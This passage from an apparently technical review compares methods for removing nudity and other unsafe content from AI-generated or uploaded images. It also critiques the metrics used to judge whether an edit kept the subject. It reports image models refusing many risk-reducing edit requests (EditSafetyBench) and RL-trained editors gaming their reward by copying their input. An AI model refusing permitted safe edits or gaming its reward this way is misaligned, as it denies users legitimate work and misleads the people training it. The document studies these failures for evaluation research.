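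The score is useful because it depends on what the user asked for. If the prompt mentions a man in a kitchen, an empty kitchen should score lower than a clothed man. However, the added words are only a hint, and the scoring model might still give a naked man a higher score because the rest of the prompt describes one.

### Training on matched pairs

In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) address the problem during training by showing the model what should replace a naked body. Like Park and colleagues, they use matched pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They generated 1,100 pictures of nudity and dropped 27 in which a classifier found no nudity. They then used an editing model to put clothes on the people in the rest, and kept the 1,000 pairs whose two pictures were most alike in structure.

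Their method, PAIR, trains the generator to respond to the unsafe prompt with the noise prediction

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{safe}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}-\epsilon_{\text{safe}}),\qquad \eta=7,$$

where the terms on the right are a frozen model's predictions when it receives the safe or the unsafe half of the pair. Erased Stable Diffusion uses the same formula with an empty prompt in place of the safe half. Kim and colleagues object that an empty prompt carries no information about the layout of the scene, and that mapping nudity to it also disrupts related concepts such as "person". If they are right, the objection applies to ErasePro's I2P edit as well.

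Kim and colleagues measure preservation on risky prompts with SSIM, which compares the local pixel structure of the original and altered pictures. Their method, PAIR, left 2.67% of pictures unsafe with an SSIM of 75.11, compared with 8.00% and 74.61 for Erased Stable Diffusion. Another method, SPM, had the highest SSIM, 80.69, but they call that score uninformative because SPM left 25% of pictures unsafe. When they deliberately corrupted all of PAIR's training pairs, its unsafe share rose to 11.33% and its SSIM also rose, to 78.12.

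The pairs clearly help with removal. In a simpler training setup, replacing the empty prompt with the pairs cut the unsafe share from 12.00% to 4.33%. But SSIM fell slightly, from 74.78 to 73.50, so the evidence that the pairs preserve more of the image is weak. SSIM may be a poor measure of this because, like LPIPS, it counts needed changes as well as needless ones.

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 volunteers to compare the results of four methods on 50 prompts, judging them first on removal of nudity, then on faithfulness to the original scene, then on naturalness. The volunteers chose PAIR 49.2% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. None of the other papers comes as close to inspecting the risky pictures systematically, but a picture could be the best of the four and still be missing the person.

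None of the papers reports how often people disappear. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by running a person detector on the original and altered pictures generated from each prompt with the same random seed, then counting the pairs in which only the original contains people.

### Thirty-six alarms and no recognisable nudity

The detector can also report nudity that isn't there. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, trained a generator on 109 pictures of nudity and clothed versions of the same pictures. They add noise to the naked version $z^{\text{src}}$ to get $z_t$, and train the model to predict

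$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t},$$

where $z^{\text{ref}}$ is the clothed version and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of image and noise in the mix. Subtracting this prediction from the noisy picture of a naked person gives the clothed one.

They then tested the model with prompts designed to bring the nudity back. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but their own evaluation found no recognisable nudity in any of them. The false alarms included censor-like blur, male torsos, people who were covered up, suits of armour and puppets.

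Xiang and colleagues count a picture as unsafe only if female breasts or nipples, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. They ask a model judge one question about visible anatomy and another about whether the picture as a whole is a nude. Both answers must pass a threshold, and either confidence in the anatomy answer must be very high or NudeNet's confidence must be at least 70%.

On 83 labelled pictures, this rule found 15 of the 19 unsafe ones and raised no false alarms on the other 64. Those figures probably overstate its accuracy, because Xiang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same pictures. The rule can still support their finding of zero unsafe cases out of 118, even though it misses about a fifth of unsafe pictures. If two of the 118 had really been unsafe, the chance of missing both would be about 4%, assuming that misses are independent and no more common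 than in the labelled set.

The choice of rule also changes the baseline. NudeNet flagged nudity in 94.1% of the original model's pictures from standard prompts, while the new rule flagged it in 35.6%. Some of that gap must come from NudeNet's false alarms and some comes from the new rule's narrower definition, which leaves out male chests. The new rule may also have missed some nudity.

NudeNet doesn't always overcount. Kim and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7, higher than the 0.45 that Xiang and colleagues used, and counted only four types of body part. With those settings, NudeNet flagged 29.67% of the original model's pictures, while a model judge flagged 51.00%.

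The new rule corrects the false alarms but still doesn't measure preservation, so clothing, cropping, mosaics and strong blur all count as success. This matters for VisualErase, which sometimes paints clothes and sometimes a blur over the body, even though its training examples show only clothes. Xiang and colleagues don't say how often each happens. Unlike the new rule, NudeNet flagged some of the blurred pictures, although for the wrong reason.

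### Should a risky prompt get a usable picture?

Blur is a failure only if the prompt should have produced a proper picture. SafeGen, the 2024 system that Park and colleagues warn about, blurs unsafe pictures on purpose. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) describes the results as mosaics.

SafeText itself doesn't specify what the generator should draw. Hu and colleagues change only the text encoder, by minimising

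$$L_u-\lambda L_e.$$

Here $L_u$ measures how much the encoder's output changes for safe prompts, and $L_e$ measures the same for unsafe ones. Training therefore keeps the outputs for safe prompts close to the originals and pushes those for unsafe prompts away from their old meaning, but not towards any particular new one. The recommended version of $L_e$ is largest when the new output is at right angles to the old one.

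Hu and colleagues say that with SafeText, unsafe prompts will produce "non-harmful images", but they don't describe what those images show. They report that SafeText removed at least 98.4% of detected nudity on each of seven sets of unsafe prompts. On safe prompts, its images stayed much closer to the original model's than those of six other methods, with an LPIPS of about 0.21 compared with 0.50 or more. Its results on safe prompts are therefore especially weak evidence of how it changes images for unsafe ones.

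In a side experiment, they skipped the training and rotated the original encoder's output for unsafe prompts, keeping its length the same. This removed 99.3% of the detected nudity. Stretching the output, with the same limit on the total change, removed only 35.7%. Rotation changes what the prompt means to the generator, and changing it to almost any other meaning is apparently enough to prevent most detections.

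Lee and colleagues' finished method has two versions. One sends the target concept in random directions, and the other sends it towards a meaningful substitute to keep it from "degenerating into noise". For nudity, they find the substitute by subtracting the difference between phrases like "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", which should leave the woman and the apartment in place.

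There is a reasonable case for giving unsafe requests no usable picture, though Hu and colleagues don't make it. A mosaic is a refusal, and someone who asks for pornography has no particular claim to a tasteful portrait instead. The user can also see that the model has refused, whereas a clothed substitute changes the request without saying so. The usual alternative is a filter that blocks the finished picture, but as Chen and colleagues point out, people who have the model's code or weights can get around one. A refusal trained into the weights should be harder to remove. Developers also don't have to choose a replacement, which Lee and colleagues say is inherently ambiguous for a concept as abstract as nudity.

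The main objection is that many risky prompts aren't requests for anything forbidden. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen the I2P prompts, it classified only 229 as unsafe, about 5% of the full collection. Kim and colleagues' sample prompts from their nudity test include "assassin striking its victim by bouguereau", a girl in pajamas, and a man described as "fully clothed". Li and colleagues also note that some of the sexual prompts in I2P don't produce harmful pictures.

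When a harmless prompt produces nudity, the fault is in the generator. A user who asked for a girl in pajamas should get a girl in pajamas, not a mosaic. Destroying the image is easier to defend when the prompt explicitly asks for nudity.

SafeText's training data leaves out the hard cases, which are the prompts between clearly safe and clearly unsafe. Hu and colleagues drew the data from a collection that rates how unsafe prompts are on a scale from 0 to 32. They used prompts rated 0 or 1 as safe examples and prompts rated above 8 as unsafe ones. They don't report what happens to prompts rated from 2 to 8.

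## Repairing a finished image while keeping what it showed

Some systems leave the generator unchanged and repair its finished images, or repair photographs that people upload. Because the image already exists, a developer can specify which parts a repair must keep. Published systems differ widely in what they keep. SafeEditor is designed to preserve what the user meant, ReVision keeps everything outside a box, SafetyPairs checks a list of facts, and Unsafe2Safe keeps whatever a later task needs.

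### Keeping what the user meant

SafeEditor is a single model that takes an image, writes out its reasoning about a set of content policies, and generates a safer version. It repeats this on its own output until it returns only text, which means it accepts the image.

Its training data began with 27,253 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a picture for each one, and GPT-4o checked the picture against the written policy for its category, such as violence. If the picture broke the policy, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt, changing as little as possible, and Stable Diffusion drew a new picture from it. Of the 21,753 unsafe prompts, 12,595 took one round and 1,788 took four. The other 5,500 prompts were harmless, and GPT-4o accepted the pictures for all but 35 of them.

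The "after" picture in each pair is therefore a new image that Stable Diffusion drew from text alone, not an edit of the "before" picture, so it reliably keeps only what the new prompt mentions. The developers argue that a small change in wording leads to a small change in the image, and the overall look stays similar in their published examples. But nothing in the process would preserve a particular man's face or the pattern on his kitchen tiles.

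Some training examples also delete the subject. One prompt was for an aeroplane in a bomb blast, with more fire and smoke. GPT-4o rewrote it as a plane flying peacefully with no explosion, and after one more round it accepted a picture of a plane above the clouds. The explosion was the main part of the prompt. GPT-4o had also suggested stylising the scene so that it clearly wasn't a real event, which would have kept more of the request.

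The finished model handles some cases much better. In one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a nude figure from a prompt that didn't explicitly ask for nudity. SafeEditor's written reasoning included adding a garment such as a kimono, and the edited image showed a portrait of a person in a patterned kimono with an ornament in her hair. The image of the naked man in his kitchen needs the same kind of repair, which would keep him in the picture and add clothes.

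In the next round, SafeEditor accepted the portrait because it broke no policy, without comparing it with the original. During training, the model receives the user's prompt only in the first round, and later rounds start from the latest picture alone. If the first edit had produced a kimono on a stand, the input to later rounds would not have shown that the original included a person.

The developers have GPT-4o rate each picture against its prompt to measure whether edits respect the user's intent. "Good" earns 3 points and is for pictures that treat the unsafe idea in an abstract or artistic way, stay close to what the user wanted and have some positive emotional value. "Fair" earns 2, and "Poor" earns 1 and covers pictures that avoid the unsafe content "without meaningful reinterpretation". A mountain lake or a grey frame should get a "Poor", so this score penalises replacement directly.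 However, GPT-4o rates the picture without seeing the original, so the score can't show whether the same man is still there. A plain photograph of him in a shirt might also lose points for not being artistic.

The table compares SafeEditor with two methods that act on the prompt instead of the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated all the pictures from two sets of risky prompts.

| Method | Judged safe | Intent score | CLIP score | Human preference score |
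|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.26% | 1.790 | 33.57 | 0.6825 |
| PromptGuard | 96.92% | 1.688 | 25.06 | 0.7224 |
| SAFREE | 93.84% | 1.862 | 32.34 | 0.6644 |
| SafeEditor | 94.35% | 1.878 | 32.55 | 0.6957 |

PromptGuard has the best safety result and the worst match with the prompts. It also has the highest human preference score, from a model trained to predict which pictures people like. That score evidently doesn't reflect the loss of what the user asked for.

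SafeEditor has the best intent score, but at 1.878 it is still below "Fair", so the share of pictures rated "Poor" must be about 12 percentage points higher than the share rated "Good". Its CLIP score drops by only one point overall, but only 15% of the original pictures were unsafe. If SafeEditor changed only those, their scores fell by about 7 points on average, not far from PromptGuard's overall drop of 8.5.

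The LPIPS figures are weaker evidence of small edits than they look. SafeEditor scored 0.5073 and the unprotected model 0.5074. An image compared with an untouched copy of itself would score zero, so the unprotected model's images must have been compared with something else. The appendix describes comparing generated pictures with the original MS-COCO photographs. If the figures come from that comparison, they show that SafeEditor leaves harmless pictures alone, but they don't measure its repairs.

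*SafeEditor* also reports wrongly rejecting only 0.35% of safe pictures on the I2P prompts, compared with 37.67% for ImageGuard, a filter that checks finished pictures. But ImageGuard makes a single decision, while SafeEditor is counted as wrong only if it still judges a safe picture unacceptable after three rounds. The 0.35% therefore excludes harmless pictures that it altered needlessly and then accepted.

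The developers acknowledge that degrading a picture is a trivial way to make it safer. In their tests, a version of SafeEditor trained without the written reasoning produced fewer unsafe pictures than the full model, but its pictures matched their prompts less well. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the full model had the better CLIP score on over 400 more pictures than this version did. The full model also showed signs of "over-caution" after several rounds, when picture quality started to fall.

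### Keeping everything outside a box

Singh and colleagues set a stricter requirement for ReVision, which may change only the region of the picture that contained the violation. One of their reasons is that if a safety system damages whatever is near a violation, an attacker can provoke that damage on purpose and use the results to discredit the service.

ReVision first gives the picture and a written policy to a vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each violation, the model returns a description of the content, such as "image of a naked woman", and a safe replacement, such as "image of a clothed woman". It also returns the words to change and a box around the violation. An existing editor, LOCATEdit, then uses its attention to those words to select which parts of the picture to edit.

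LOCATEdit's mask can spread to similar things nearby. In a picture of a naked woman next to a clothed man, it altered the man as well. ReVision prevents this by keeping only the part of the mask inside the box:

$$M'=M\wedge G,$$

where $M$ is LOCATEdit's mask and $G$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it.

Singh and colleagues tested this on 800 generated pictures, half of which contained two or three separate people or objects. The table shows LPIPS outside the box (lower is better).

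| Content | LOCATEdit alone | ReVision |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Celebrities | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Violence and weapons | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| Several people or objects | 0.166 | 0.058 |

The box matters most in crowded pictures, where it raised the background PSNR from 18.21 to 28.01. This means the typical pixel error fell from about 12% of the full brightness range to about 4%. The box made almost no difference in pictures with a single nude figure.

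These figures leave out the inside of the box, where a subject would disappear. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their human study covers damage there.

In that study, 35 student volunteers each looked at 36 images, half original and half edited, and no one saw both versions of the same picture. They recognised the prohibited content in 95.56% of judgments of the original images and 15.40% of judgments of the edited ones. Many of the answers counted as recognising it after editing gave only a general description, such as "superhero". Excluding those lowers the rate to 10.16%, or 64 of 630 judgments.

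The volunteers said only whether they could recognise nudity, a weapon, a public figure or some other restricted content, not whether anything harmless was missing. The study is good evidence that ReVision removes violations, but it doesn't show what is left inside the box, because eighteen grey frames would have brought the recognition rate down to zero.

Another of their measurements is more useful for this. They compare how well each picture matches its safe description and its unsafe one:

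$$\Delta=\text{CLIP}(I,\text{safe})-\text{CLIP}(I,\text{unsafe}).$$

For nudity, $\Delta$ rose from −0.089 to +0.078. Destroying the picture could account for more than half of that rise, because a grey frame matches neither description and would probably have a $\Delta$ near zero. But Singh and colleagues also report that the match with the unsafe description fell by 0.138, so the match with the safe description must have risen by about 0.029 to give the total rise of 0.167. Removing the woman would probably lower the match with "image of a clothed woman", so the typical repair seems to have kept a person in the picture. Some repairs may still have deleted the person, since these figures are averages.

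### Asking questions about the result

SafetyPairs makes matched pictures to test safety classifiers, so its edits must be very careful. A language model gets a caption of an unsafe picture and an explanation of what makes the picture unsafe. It then writes an edit instruction of under 15 words, which should change as little as possible and leave the composition alone.

The language model also writes roughly five yes-or-no questions, along with the correct answers for the edited image. Some questions check what should stay the same, and others check what should change. After an editing model makes the edit, GPT-4o answers the questions from the new image, which is rejected if any answer is wrong.

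The questions below are invented, for the man in his kitchen.

| Question | Required answer | Man clothed | Man removed | Grey frame | Untouched copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone naked? | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Is a man standing at the stove? | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| Is he wearing clothes? | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Is there a window above the sink? | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |

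The first question works like a compliance check, and both the empty kitchen and the grey frame pass it. They fail because other questions require something to be present. A checklist of only questions like "Is anyone naked?" would not catch deletion, however long it was.

A similarity score combines the whole picture into one number, so it can miss the deletion of a small figure. *SafetyPairs* provides some evidence that image encoders have the same weakness. The CLIP encoder inside one vision-language model produced very similar vectors for the safe and unsafe pictures in each pair. If a weapon in someone's hand barely changes the vector, a missing bystander may barely change it either. A separate question about the man gets its own answer, so a well-preserved kitchen can't make up for his deletion.

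The check rejected about 72% of edits for failing at least one question. The developers then inspected the rest and found that 23% of those didn't match the edit instruction, so about 22 of every 100 edits passed both checks. The final dataset has 1,510 pairs.

The 23% means that about 6% of all edits passed the questions wrongly, which matters for anyone who wants to use the questions without human review. The program makes up to twelve attempts per picture. If the editor couldn't produce any good edits, and each attempt had the same independent error rate, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 55%.

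Part of the problem may lie in the questions. In one example from the language model's instructions, a masked attacker with a knife corners a terrified man in an alley. The edit replaces the knife with a baseball bat, and the two sample questions are whether the attacker is holding a knife and whether he is holding a bat. An empty alley would fail the second question. But if the editor removed the victim, both answers would still be right, because the check covers only what the questions mention, and neither question is about something that should stay the same.

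### Keeping what a later task needs

*Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) edits photographs to protect privacy rather than to remove indecent content, so that people can use them to train other models without exposing anyone's identity. A vision-language model flags private content and writes two captions, one with the private details and one without. A language model then suggests new identities and generic replacements for things like name tags, and an image editor makes the changes. The layout, objects and actions are supposed to stay the same.

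Most of their privacy measures would reward destroying the picture, because they treat similarity to the original as "cheating" and count a larger LPIPS distance as better. Their model judge rates how hard it is to link the new picture to the people and things in the old one. Its instructions are to ignore image quality and give the full 100 points to a totally different pair, so replacing the original with an unrelated picture of a mountain lake would get a perfect score.

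Their main guardrail metric is whether the repaired pictures still work as training data. They train a model on the altered pictures and test it on unaltered ones. The table shows results for a collection of indoor scenes, where the model has to name the type of room. Lower similarity in the table means better privacy. DeepPrivacy2 and FaceAnon are earlier systems that alter faces and bodies.

| Training pictures | Accuracy | Face similarity | Text similarity |
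|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 83.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 84.0% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| FaceAnon | 84.0% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Unsafe2Safe | 80.7% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Unsafe2Safe protects privacy much better, especially for visible text, but lowers accuracy by about three percentage points. On Caltech101, a collection of pictures of objects, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.9%.

These tests do detect some ways of complying that preserve nothing useful. When Dinh and Jin discarded every flagged picture, the simplest way to protect privacy, accuracy on the indoor scenes fell to 51.1%. A training set full of grey frames would presumably lower accuracy too.

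But a task only protects the parts of an image needed to perform it. A kitchen can still be recognised after the man in it is deleted, and may even be easier to recognise. The caption without private details doesn't necessarily help, because the instructions for writing it allow a phrase like "a person" but don't require one. If the caption leaves the man out, deleting him from the image isn't penalised there either.

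Anonymising the Caltech101 pictures greatly changed the apparent racial mix of the people in them, but accuracy hardly reflects this. Of the racial labels a vision-language model gave to people in the original pictures, 80% were White and 3% were Black. After anonymisation, the figures were 38% and 26%. Dinh and Jin count this as an improvement because a more even mix makes the pictures less specific to the original people. That is reasonable for a training set, but it would be a serious failure if someone had asked for a safer version of a family photograph.

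Captioning is a more demanding task because captions usually mention the people in a picture. Training on the anonymised pictures lowered a standard caption score slightly, from 1.413 to 1.363. But accuracy on questions about pictures rose from 60.6% with the originals to 70.9% with the anonymised versions. Anonymising a picture can't make it more faithful to the original, so something else must have affected that result, which makes it weak evidence that the edits preserved the pictures' content.

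Dinh and Jin also use a direct check when they build training data for their own editor. They use CLIP to score how well the edited image matches the public caption, divide that by the original image's score for the same caption, and discard the edit if the ratio is 0.7 or less. This removed 7.35% of the edits. Dividing by the original's score sensibly allows for captions that matched poorly to begin with, but the threshold still lets an edit lose almost 30% of the original score.

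### When deletion is the right edit

An editor can still remove part of an image. If a man in his kitchen is holding a gun, the editor can take away the gun and leave his hand empty. ReVision does this in one of its published examples, where the edited version shows "a person holding nothing". SafeEditor replaced the bloodstains in a picture of a tennis player with splashes of water and kept the woman and her racket.

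Replacing an object isn't always better than removing it. In the SafetyPairs example, the smallest edit leaves the attacker with the baseball bat still threatening his victim, so the new picture arguably breaks the same rule against showing violence.

People can be removable too. Deleting a stranger from the background of a family's holiday photograph protects the stranger's privacy, and the family loses nothing. But the same person could be the subject of someone else's photograph. Similarly, a sword may be a threat in one picture and the subject of another, such as a museum catalogue photograph. A general rule like "keep the people and remove the weapons" would wrongly keep the stranger in the holiday photograph and remove the sword from the catalogue.

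Someone therefore has to state the required content for each picture. These examples are invented.

| Picture | Must go | Must stay | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked man in his kitchen | The nudity | The man, his pose and the kitchen | What he wears |
| Tennis player with blood on her shirt | The blood | The player, her racket and the court | The colour of the shirt |
| Family on a beach with a stranger behind them | The stranger's identity | The family and the beach | Whether the stranger is replaced or removed |

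Each row can be turned into questions like those in SafetyPairs. A compliance check leaves out the middle column. GuardPaint's fidelity test takes that column's content from the prompt, which works only if the prompt names the subject.

If an uploaded photograph has no prompt, a captioning model could draft the list and the user, who knows which of the people on the beach are family, could correct it. The list has to be written before the edit, because one written afterward would just describe the result, as ForceForget's captions do. It should also cover more than the violation. SafetyPairs gives its captioning model the safety policy so that the caption will include anything relevant to it, but that could lead the model to overlook harmless things that a repair should keep.

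### Refusing to make a picture safer

An editor can also avoid producing unsafe pictures by refusing every request, which gives a perfect result if the only measure is the share of its outputs that break a policy. This is another degenerate solution, and it can be worse for uploaded pictures than for generated ones. A generator that refuses to draw a naked man prevents the picture from existing, but a user whose request to blur one is refused still has the original.

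In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, combines 660 safe and unsafe images with nine edit requests. Three requests aim to reduce risk, including one that asks the editor to obscure harmful content "while keeping the overall scene understandable". Three are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, and three ask for something harmful. The table shows the share of requests that each system allowed on the unsafe images.

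| System | Risk-reducing | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 79.8% | 75.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT | 79.5% | 77.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen, online service | 89.0% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen, run locally | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The image models gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini refused about one in five requests to make an unsafe picture safer. They refused requests to hide the harmful content only slightly less often than requests to adjust the brightness. Newer models from Google and OpenAI may behave differently.

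The results for sexual images are probably much worse. GPT allowed only 14.8% of all requests on unsafe images in that category. A third of the requests were risk-reducing, so even if GPT refused all the others, it allowed at most about 44% of the risk-reducing ones. It would probably refuse the man who wants to blur his own naked body before sharing the photograph.

A company should refuse to process a sexual image of a child, whatever the purpose, and a system that can't reliably identify such images may refuse a wider group of requests. A fair evaluation would still report refusals separately from both good and bad edits.

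EditSafetyBench records only whether a system returned an edited image, and Yang and colleagues state that they don't measure the outcome. A grey frame or an untouched copy would therefore count as an allowed request. The local version of Qwen allowed every request, but that doesn't show that it made any picture safer. The benchmark would need a second stage that checks whether the harmful content is gone and the rest of the scene is still there.

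The model that looks for violations can also refuse. When Singh and colleagues tried GPT-4o as ReVision's detector, it declined to answer for 41 of the 800 pictures, and 40 of those 41 contained public figures. They counted these refusals as missed detections. A working system that treated "no answer" as "no violation found" would release those pictures unedited.

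## Editors that copy the input or lose the subject

A repair should leave most of an image unchanged, so an obvious remedy for deletion and destruction is to reward the editor for preservation too. The best evidence on the effects of doing this comes from general editors, which follow instructions such as "make the bicycle red". None of the experiments below tried to remove forbidden content, but these editors have to balance similar demands, and one of them learned to return its input unchanged.

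### A reward for doing nothing

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an open editor. For each instruction, the editor made 16 candidate edits, and a model judge called FIRM-Edit-8B gave each one two scores from 1 to 5. Execution measures whether the requested change was made, and the judge is told to ignore any other changes. Consistency measures whether anything else changed, regardless of whether the edit succeeded. An untouched copy should therefore get the lowest score for execution and the highest for consistency.

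They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and gave them equal weight:

$$R=0.5\,\text{Consistency}+0.5\,\text{Execution}.$$

The editor began returning pictures nearly identical to its input. Zhao and colleagues explain that consistency was much easier to raise than execution. They next tried

$$R=0.4\,\text{Consistency}+0.6\,\text{Execution}.$$

Their main text says that this only slightly reduced the copying. Their appendix says that execution partly recovered but the editor then neglected consistency. The formula they settled on, Consistency-Modulated Execution (CME), multiplies the scores instead:

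$$R=\text{Execution}\times(0.6+0.4\,\text{Consistency}).$$

If execution is zero, the reward is zero however well the picture is preserved.

The table shows the trained editors' scores on two public tests. GEdit-Bench scores run from 0 to 10, and its semantic consistency score mainly reflects whether the edit followed the instruction. ImgEdit scores go up to 5. Edit-R1 is an earlier method that takes its reward from the output probabilities of a different judge.

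| Reward | Semantic consistency | Picture quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Edit-R1 | 4.08 | 5.05 | 4.06 | 2.75 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 execution, 0.4 consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| CME | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The editor that copies its input has the best picture quality of the five, presumably because the originals were good pictures. A guardrail metric for quality would not have detected the copying. Copying lowered the editor's overall score by 86% on GEdit-Bench but only by half on ImgEdit.

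The reward curves show a similar pattern, with the reward rising steadily throughout training only under CME. Separate curves for the two scores show that training with equal weights drove up consistency but neglected execution, and that changing the weights didn't remove the trade-off. The total alone could be misleading, since a perfect copy of the input earns 0.5 under equal weights.

*ProductConsistency* (2026), which trains an editor to keep a product looking the same when its surroundings change, also ran into this problem. One version of the reward used an image encoder to compare the product in the original and edited pictures. The editor trained with that version got the best automated scores of the rewards tested because it had learned to reproduce its input.

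### Sums, products and gates

Suppose the instruction for the photograph of the naked man in his kitchen is "remove the nudity". Execution then works like a compliance check. The scores below are invented, and an edit needs at least 0.7 on both to pass the gate.

| Edit | Execution | Preservation | Equal-weight sum | Product | Geometric mean | CME | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 | Fail |
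| Man deleted | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.82 | Fail |
| Man clothed well | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 | Pass |
| Man clothed badly | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.34 | Fail |

The well-clothed man wins under every rule, though with a weighted sum he wins only if preservation has between about 17% and 86% of the weight. Below that range the deletion wins, and above it the copy wins.

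Equal weights led to copying even though they are well inside the range, possibly because the editor couldn't yet clothe the man well. An editor in training learns from comparisons between its own attempts. If its best attempt at the edit is the bad one, the equal-weight sum is higher for the copy, by 0.52 to 0.50. An editor could learn to copy on difficult instructions and then start copying on easy ones too. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their remark that consistency was easier to improve.

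CME also changes the price of doing less. Under equal weights, an editor can always give up 0.1 of execution in return for 0.1 of consistency and lose nothing. Under CME, the gain in consistency needed to offset a small loss of execution is

$$\frac{0.6+0.4\,C}{0.4\,E}$$

times as large as the loss, where $E$ is execution and $C$ is consistency. At $E=0.8$ and $C=0.7$ the ratio is 2.75. For an editor that has nearly stopped editing, with $E=0.2$ and $C=0.95$, it is about 12. The closer the editor gets to copying, the more strongly CME pushes it back.

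The product and geometric mean of two scores always rank edits in the same order, because the geometric mean is the square root of the product. The choice between them matters only when a program averages the combined scores or uses their size in training. Neither sets a minimum for the individual scores, so an edit with perfect execution and preservation of 0.5 has a product of 0.50, slightly more than the 0.49 of an edit that scores 0.7 on both.

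A gate sets a minimum, but the badly clothed man and the untouched copy fail it equally. An editor rewarded only for passing would get no more reward for a clumsy attempt than for copying the input. This matters less in GuardPaint, which uses its gates to choose among finished edits.

### When one of the scores is wrong

All of these rules depend on accurate scores. Suppose the judge fails to detect that the man is missing and gives the deletion 0.90 for preservation instead of 0.60. The deletion's product rises to 0.88 and its CME reward to 0.94, so it scores higher on both than the edit with the well-clothed man. It also passes the gate, as a misjudged deletion could in GuardPaint.

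A smaller mistake is enough for the deletion to win. Its preservation score only has to reach 0.81 under the product, or 0.73 under CME. CME gives less weight to consistency than the product does, so it is harder to exploit by copying but easier to exploit by deleting.

Errors of this size are realistic. On a test set, FIRM-Edit-8B's consistency scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.73 points on the 1-to-5 scale, or about 0.18 after rescaling, which is more than the 0.13 needed to make the deletion win under CME. Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model that Zhao and colleagues used as the starting point for their judge, was off by 1.12 points.

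They reduced the error by changing how they made the training data. Models were poor at judging an edit directly but good at describing how two pictures differ, so one model listed the differences and another used the list to score the edit.

A judge that follows the rules perfectly can still be lenient about deletion, because the consistency scale allows a score of 4 for a picture with one significant unintended change. If the editor does everything it was asked but also deletes a bystander, CME could fall only from 1.0 to 0.9. The judge is also told to ignore small differences in blur and noise.

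The wording of the instruction matters at least as much. The empty kitchen satisfies "remove the nudity", but if the instruction is "put clothes on the man", the same image should get the lowest execution score, and its CME reward drops to zero.

But requiring a subject isn't always enough. Zhao and colleagues also trained an image generator, at first rewarding it only for following the prompt. When a short prompt only named some objects, the generator tended to draw black shadows of them, which scored well with the judge but had almost no content. They fixed this by multiplying the instruction score by $0.4+0.6\times\text{Quality}$, which gives quality more weight than CME gives consistency.

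### Counting how often the subject disappears

Most measures in this field would lower an edit's score only slightly if the subject vanished. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) count vanished subjects directly in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*. Their benchmark, SEAM-Bench, has 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as a blue bicycle and a red one, or a person sitting and a person standing.

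An image generator draws the first description. It then starts again from the same noise and draws the second, which tends to keep the scene similar. A model judge answers yes-or-no questions about the result, and the edit succeeds only if all of these are true:

- the subject is still there
- the old attribute is gone
- the new attribute has appeared

"Context lost" is the share of edits in which the subject disappears. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded any pair whose starting picture lacked the subject or the old attribute, or already had the new one. This left 240 pairs for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

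The judge also answers 7 to 13 questions about details that should stay the same, such as whether there is a brick wall behind the bicycle. The preservation error is the average change in the judge's probability of answering "yes".

| Method | Edits that succeeded | Context lost | Preservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80.4% | 6.2% | 0.225 |
| Best of 4 | 88.8% | 4.2% | 0.219 |
| Best of 8 | 91.2% | 2.1% | 0.219 |
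| FK steering | 87.5% | 4.6% | 0.224 |
| TrailMix | 92.5% | 2.9% | 0.217 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 73.8% | 4.2% | 0.165 |
| SEGA | 80.4% | 6.2% | 0.225 |
| Universal Guidance | 25.8% | 25.0% | 0.340 |
| FreeDoM | 37.1% | 16.2% | 0.371 |

The paper's own method, TrailMix, develops four pictures at once, quickly previews how each will turn out, and replaces the less promising ones with copies of the better ones. FK steering does something similar with rougher previews. On SDXL, a larger generator, TrailMix succeeded in 97.8% of 283 edits and never lost the subject.

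Choosing the best of several attempts made lost subjects rarer, whereas with a plain compliance check it could easily make them more common. The difference is probably due to the reward, which compares a judge's confidence that the new attribute is present with its confidence that the old one remains. If an edit meant to turn a red bicycle blue removes the bicycle instead, both confidences should be low, so the image shouldn't score well. A different judge grades the final results.

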